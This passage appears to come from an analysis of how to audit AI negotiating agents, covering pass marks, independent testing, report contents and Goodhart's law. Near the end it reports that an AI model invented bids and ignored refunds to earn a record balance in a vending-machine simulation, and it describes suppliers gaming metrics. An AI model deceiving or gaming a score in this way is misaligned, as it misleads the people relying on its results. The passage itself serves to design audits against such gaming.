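*Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) notes that any specific welfare formula requires value judgements. Choosing a measurement requires them too. The city would favour the efficiency ratio, which rewards its preferred plan, while the conservation body would rather measure the smallest gain. The parties should therefore agree on the measurements and pass marks before anyone sees the results. They might require a match rate of at least 90% and an average Nash ratio of at least 95%.

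Each party should also be able to add test cases, since it knows best how an agreement could hurt it. Someone other than the agents' supplier should run the tests. The parties can't rely on suppliers to publish results that embarrass them, though suppliers sometimes do, as Anthropic did with its teams of agents. The authority isn't neutral either, because poor audit results would reflect badly on its own design.

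A useful report would include:

- the announced rule, and the definition of every measurement;
- how often each outcome occurred, including failed talks;
- each stakeholder's average and worst result;
- the number of runs, and the models and instructions behind them;
- the results of the swaps and other tests, including those that went badly.

Outsiders need the clients' exact utilities and fallbacks to check the calculations, but agents that know them may demand more, as Erdogan and colleagues found. The authority could show this information to an independent auditor in confidence and publish only the totals.

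The main objection to publishing is that a measure tends to become less reliable once people are rewarded for improving it, which economists call Goodhart's law. If the authority made the efficiency ratio its headline figure, a supplier could raise it by steering the agents towards plan A. Leaving failed talks out of the average would raise the ratio from 92.1% to 95.5% without any change in behaviour. Combining several goals in one score does not prevent this. In the benchmark of Shi and colleagues, a strategy of always choosing among the most efficient recipients beat all 20 models on a score designed to reward a balance between goals. According to TechRepublic, Claude Opus 5 also invented bids and ignored refunds in the vending-machine simulation where it earned a record balance.

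The authority can make cheating harder by keeping some test cases secret until it has used them, and by publishing measurements that are hard to manipulate all at once. Keeping the measurements themselves secret would be worse than the cheating, because the conservation body could then never show that the agents had broken the rule.

The match rate is a safer target than most because it measures how often the agents do what the authority promised. A supplier that tunes the agents to always choose the plan with the largest Nash product has delivered that promise. The remaining incentive is to manipulate the inputs. For example, if the authority accepts the city's inflated claim of a fallback of 50, A becomes the Nash choice and the match rate in the audit rises from 30% to 55%, even though every negotiation ended as before. An auditor should therefore check the fallbacks, the utilities and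 the list of plans at least as carefully as the outcomes.
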